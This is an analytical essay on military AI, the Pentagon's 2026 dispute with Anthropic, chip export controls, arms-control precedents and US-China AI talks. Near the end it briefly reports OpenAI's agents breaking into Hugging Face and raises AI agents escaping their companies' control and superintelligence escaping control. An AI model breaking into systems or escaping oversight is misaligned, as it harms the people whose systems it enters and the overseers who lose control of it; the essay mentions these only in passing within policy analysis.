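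The public cannot tell how carefully the US military makes targeting decisions with AI. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found in 2024 that with the Maven targeting system, about 20 soldiers could do work that had needed roughly 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This leaves far fewer people who could notice an error or raise an objection.

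Russia and Ukraine have both moved towards autonomous drones because each side jams the other's radio signals. In many Ukrainian drones, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the last few hundred metres if the connection fails. The pilot then cannot call the drone back if a civilian appears. Such guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. That claim comes from Russia's enemy. Ukrainian companies are working towards the same ability. The pressure of the war seems to explain these choices better than either country's political system does.

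China has not fought a war with these weapons, so outsiders mostly study what its army buys. The Georgetown centre examined about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from eight months of 2020 and found 343 AI-related contracts for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and target recognition. It estimated that the army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military did. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

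These records omit secret purchases and do not show who must approve an attack. Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, China has proposed a ban that would cover little beyond lethal machines that nobody could stop once they had started. Human review in the Chinese army may be stricter than in Israel's or much looser. No Chinese officer has described it to a journalist, and one who did would probably go to prison.

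### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the United States had a public dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions on the use of Claude for more than a year. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop them all and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

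Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible in the second. Its terms already allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, so the surveillance condition protected only Americans. Anthropic also could not see what the military did with Claude, so both conditions depended on the military keeping its promises in the contract.

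On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without conditions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use an emergency law to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

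The government argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. It also objected to a remark from a December 2025 meeting at which, according to an official, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably worry about that, but the government could not show that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the military had installed it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the same official wrote to Anthropic about their draft contract that "we are very close here".

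Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond. The law in her case also concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she did not think Anthropic was one.

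The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority thought it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on national security. The majority also held that a supplier could be a risk without a hostile motive, and that Anthropic's ability to restrict how Claude worked was enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA is a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court.

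On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government and its dealings with contractors outside their military work.

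Supporters of the government see its dispute with Anthropic as a defence of democracy, because they think the law and the voters should set the limits on how AI is used and Anthropic's executives have no mandate to add their own. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier that can withhold a vital technology is a risk even if it means no harm. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes.

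That is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it could do and Anthropic had offered to help with. It does not justify trying to cut the company off from customers who had nothing to do with the military. A company that expects such treatment will be slower to refuse the next request. Anthropic says in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

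People who trust democracies can point out that Anthropic publicly refused the government, sued it and won in one court. The judge published officials' private emails. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers filed arguments on Anthropic's side. It is hard to imagine any of this in China, where a 2017 law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma did not sue and largely disappeared from public life.

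Sceptics answer that the president and his secretary of war ordered the punishment within a few hours, while the courts took months to reach two conflicting answers. Their more serious point is that the lawsuits concern Anthropic's rights as a company, so even if it won every appeal, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons or analyse Americans' data with another company's AI. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that its competitors had never raised such concerns. Contractual limits apply only to the AI of the company that insists on them, so a lasting limit would have to come from Congress, which had not forbidden either use when the dispute began.

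## What the comparison means for AI rules

People who disagree about how dangerous each state is can still agree on some kinds of rules. Some rules treat states differently according to who governs them. Others put the same duties on every state, or forbid particular acts, such as mass surveillance, whoever commits them. Governments mix these approaches. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls on China, and three days later President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed keeping humans in charge of military AI.

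### Rules that depend on who governs

American chip controls are the most important rules of this kind. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), testimony given to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers probably produced around a hundred times as many. He urged the government not to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. Six days later, Trump said he would allow them in return for a quarter of the revenue.

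The change had little immediate effect. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Asia Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip but Nvidia had delivered none. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

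The November 2026 rule addresses another gap, Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, 2026). Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

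These controls on chip sales follow rivalry and the risk of smuggling more closely than regime type, though the danger of autocracy may still be a good reason to have them. Sales to Brazil now need new licences even though it is a democracy, while in July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip rules for the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. A Biden rule of January 2025, which Trump scrapped before it took effect, would have given 18 close allies almost unrestricted access to chips and capped sales to most other countries, putting India, Poland and Portugal in the same group as the Gulf monarchies.

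Companies make similar distinctions. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company majority-owned from China or another restricted region, wherever the company operates. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone so far. The ban makes sense if a Chinese parent company could pass on what its subsidiary learns, since Chinese law can oblige the parent to help the intelligence services. But the ban also shuts out harmless firms, and it does not apply to customers in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, where the law gives rulers at least as much power over companies as Chinese law does.

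Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan in September 2026. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the lasting access that Anthropic has promised. Banks already work under a similar arrangement, in which some government supervisors sit alongside employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
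3. Democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking account of how hard it is to check compliance.

He allows that the steps could happen in a different order. Starting with democracies would let evaluators learn how to inspect an AI company before anyone had to rely on their methods in a hostile country. But China would then be asked to join an arrangement it had not helped to write, while it was behind. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the plan as "fearmongering". They think China may change its mind if its own companies' models start to show signs of catastrophic risk. They also note that Trump was not interested, so the second step was in as much trouble as the third.

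A major strength of rules that depend on regime type is that they do not need the other side's consent. But if a country qualifies because its courts and legislature restrain its leaders, it should stop qualifying when those restraints fail, and no matter how the rule is drafted, the government that writes it will never apply that standard to itself.

### The same duties for everyone

China officially holds that political systems should make no difference. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "social system", and opposed exclusive groups based on ideology. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A June 2026 commentary in the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does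 not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

The objection to blocs is reasonable for a country that would be outside them, but it also serves China's interests, because China is short of chips and would benefit from equal access to them. China uses export controls too, and in 2025 it restricted sales of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In its proposals, China says much more about an equal right to develop AI than about an equal duty to admit inspectors. A foreigner worried about Chinese power gains little from that right unless China must also admit inspectors.

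Some private proposals would limit the United States and China equally heavily. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty that the two countries would lead. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, well below what leading models need, and move large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings. Someone who expects any superintelligence to escape control has little reason to exempt democracies from these limits. But a government that doubts the danger would see only the burdens, and the Trump administration told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected all central control of AI by international bodies.

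### Rules about conduct

A rule can also forbid an act to everyone. In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 banned social scoring and the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, and it has tightly limited live facial recognition by police. Such a rule avoids the argument about which governments deserve trust, and it would still apply if a democracy became less democratic.

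But the AI Act exempts military and national security uses, where democracies have been most secretive. It also does not stop European companies from selling abroad the systems it bans at home. International law has a similar gap, since neither China nor the United States accepts a treaty duty to protect the privacy of foreigners abroad. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but maintains that the treaty does not cover people outside American territory.

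Supplier countries could strengthen conduct rules by making them a condition of chip sales. An exporter could refuse to supply a police ministry that runs a surveillance system like Xinjiang's and supply one that accepts independent audits, regardless of how either country chooses its leaders. This would have changed the Gulf deals, whose conditions mostly concern China. It would not address misuse by the supplier countries themselves.

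Military AI shows how states respond to conduct rules that might bind them. In February 2023, the United States launched a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries joined, but China and Russia did not. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles that China declined to support. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Reuters.

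The American position at the United Nations moved in the same direction. The votes below were on resolutions about autonomous weapons, the first in the General Assembly and the second in its disarmament committee.

| Vote | Result | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 to 4, 11 abstentions | For | Abstained | Against |
| November 2025 | 156 to 5, 8 abstentions | Against | Abstained | Against |

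Neither resolution was binding. Russia argues that existing law is enough and wants any talks to stay in a Geneva forum that works by consensus, where it can block a result. India, which holds competitive elections, also voted against the 2023 resolution, and Israel joined the United States and Russia in voting against the 2025 one. Most democracies voted in favour both times, and so did many dictatorships. A strong military programme seems to predict opposition better than a lack of elections does. The American reversal followed a change of president, which supports the argument that foreigners can hope for better policy from a democracy after an election, though an election can also bring worse policy.

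### What earlier agreements achieved

In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, a committee that agreed on which goods members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It is the closest precedent for today's chip controls, and it did not sort countries by regime type either. Its members included Portugal, then a dictatorship, but not Sweden, a neutral democracy. In the 1980s members relaxed the rules for China, a one-party state, because it opposed Moscow.

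CoCom probably helped to keep Soviet computers years behind Western ones, although central planning was responsible for much of the gap. Some restricted technology still reached the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. One careless supplier can undermine an export ban, but AI chips have fewer suppliers than machine tools did, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chips are therefore easier to control than most technologies, but a finished AI model is a file that a thief can copy.

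The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats states unequally, but it separates them by a date, so nobody has to judge a government's character. A state counts as a nuclear power if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate about disarmament.

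In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies and partly because of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards gained wider powers in countries that accepted them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a bomb before 1967, and states without the bomb complain, with good reason, that those powers have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. A similar cut-off date for AI would favour both the United States and China, and countries such as Brazil and India would have little reason to accept it unless they received something valuable in return.

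The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite design, with equal duties and no inspectors. The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company and defence secrets without catching cheats. The ban still made such weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them, but it gives a worried neighbour little assurance that others are complying.

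The 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union equal duties and subjected both to close inspection. Together they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors outside one in Utah. The treaty worked between a democracy and a one-party state that deeply distrusted each other. Inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty, and the Americans withdrew in 2019.

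### How inspection can replace trust

A simple calculation shows why the missile treaty could work. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats without being caught and loses *L* if it is caught, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*. Cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and complying is worth nothing extra. The state therefore complies when:

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, or *p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

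If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching a cheat. This threshold doesn't depend on the state's good character, so even a ruthless government will keep such an agreement if it calculates correctly.

Regime type can still affect the chance of detecting a violation. Suppose inspectors alone have a 15% chance of finding one in either country, and in the democracy a reporter or whistleblower has a separate 20% chance of exposing it. The democracy's total chance of detection is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, which is enough to deter cheating, while the autocracy's stays at 15%, which is too low. Holding both countries to the same duties may therefore require more inspectors in the autocracy. The difference shrinks if the democracy hides the work in a classified programme, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

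In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit described one way to monitor large AI training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine.

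Inspectors could detect a forbidden project by examining a small random sample of a country's chips. If the project used 1% of the chips, examining 29 would give a 25% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. Examining about 350 would raise the chance to 97%. These figures assume that the chips record their activity accurately and that inspectors know where all of them are.

### Where the calculation fails for AI

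The example assumes that a state would gain only modestly from cheating. Some people expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all others, which would make the gain enormous.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

A state that won such a prize might also escape punishment altogether. The risk of being caught would then deter it only if others could find out early enough to act. A state that cheated on missile limits needed years to build enough missiles to matter, but an AI project that was already improving itself might leave others only weeks to respond.

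Compliance is easier if a government believes the opposite, that it would lose control of superintelligence. Such a government gains nothing by building it secretly, so *G* is zero or less and even weak inspections would be enough. So agreement about the danger may matter as much as inspection technology, and the people who most want a treaty often estimate *G* differently from those who most want to win a race.

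Violations are also harder to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a limit on AI training they would have to find every large stock of chips, including smuggled ones. American and Singaporean investigators suspect that a Singapore company, Megaspeed, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Better methods also let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit that is safe this year may be too loose next year. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have asked, in a signed statement, for tools that would let developers slow down deliberately.

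An inspector who can read training records may also learn how to build the model, which neither American nor Chinese companies would want. Shavit's fingerprints reduce this problem because they reveal little by themselves, but checking them still requires rerunning part of the training somewhere both sides trust.

The formula also assumes that the violation is deliberate. A government may not know that a company's AI agents have escaped, so the threat of punishment cannot make it prevent the accident and may lead it to hide what happened. The formula also fits domestic surveillance poorly, because other governments lose little when a government spies on its own citizens and rarely punish it. Inspections could therefore enforce a limit on training runs much better than a ban on mass surveillance, which citizens still depend on their own courts to enforce.

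### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). They met again in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, with talks to follow in November. They also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

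Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also says Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead.

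The Shenzhen meeting mainly produced a spoken understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he limited this to "major military actions", which is a much weaker promise. A drone that chooses its own target in a small clash might be allowed under the second version but not the first. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's position in broader terms, that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. No results from the planned exchange on testing have been made public.

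The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Hotlines with China have failed before. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

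A better model would be the convention on nuclear accidents that governments agreed five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to quickly report an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, including its time, place and likely causes. Democracies and dictatorships have the same duty, and hiding an accident is risky because neighbours can detect the radiation. AI accidents are easier to deny. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim did not know whose they were, and OpenAI took eight days to find out. A useful channel for reporting AI accidents would need a clear threshold and some protection for a government that reports a mistake by one of its companies.

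The talks are still worth having. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their competition makes strong joint action very difficult. A working communication channel requires much less than joint action, and it would help even two governments that considered each other wicked. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

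### China as a reason not to regulate at home

The comparison with China also affects laws that have nothing to do with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and said that authoritarian regimes were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Supporters of the failed ban on state AI laws argued that America might otherwise lose to China.

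Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He thinks the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving faster would last, that safety rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost safety takes away. He rejects all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. On the third, he argues that weaker oversight would help people who want to use AI for propaganda, cyberattacks or biological weapons, whichever country they live in.

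His evidence is uneven. A small gap in test scores does not mean that a lead has vanished, and later estimates still put China several months behind. Much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns pollution, where a company can often save money by wasting less. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may only delay its release. But a defender of deregulation has to show that the delay matters, and a two-week delay would use up little of a six-month lead. China also regulates AI while trying to catch up, and its companies already have to register and test public chatbots.

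The argument that democracies should lead in AI is a bad reason to oppose domestic AI rules. Its supporters trust democracies because legislatures, courts and the press restrain whoever holds power. Laws that make AI companies report accidents, or that stop one office from controlling an automated army, are among those restraints. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins". If a democracy gave up such laws in order to win, people in other countries would have less reason to want it to win.
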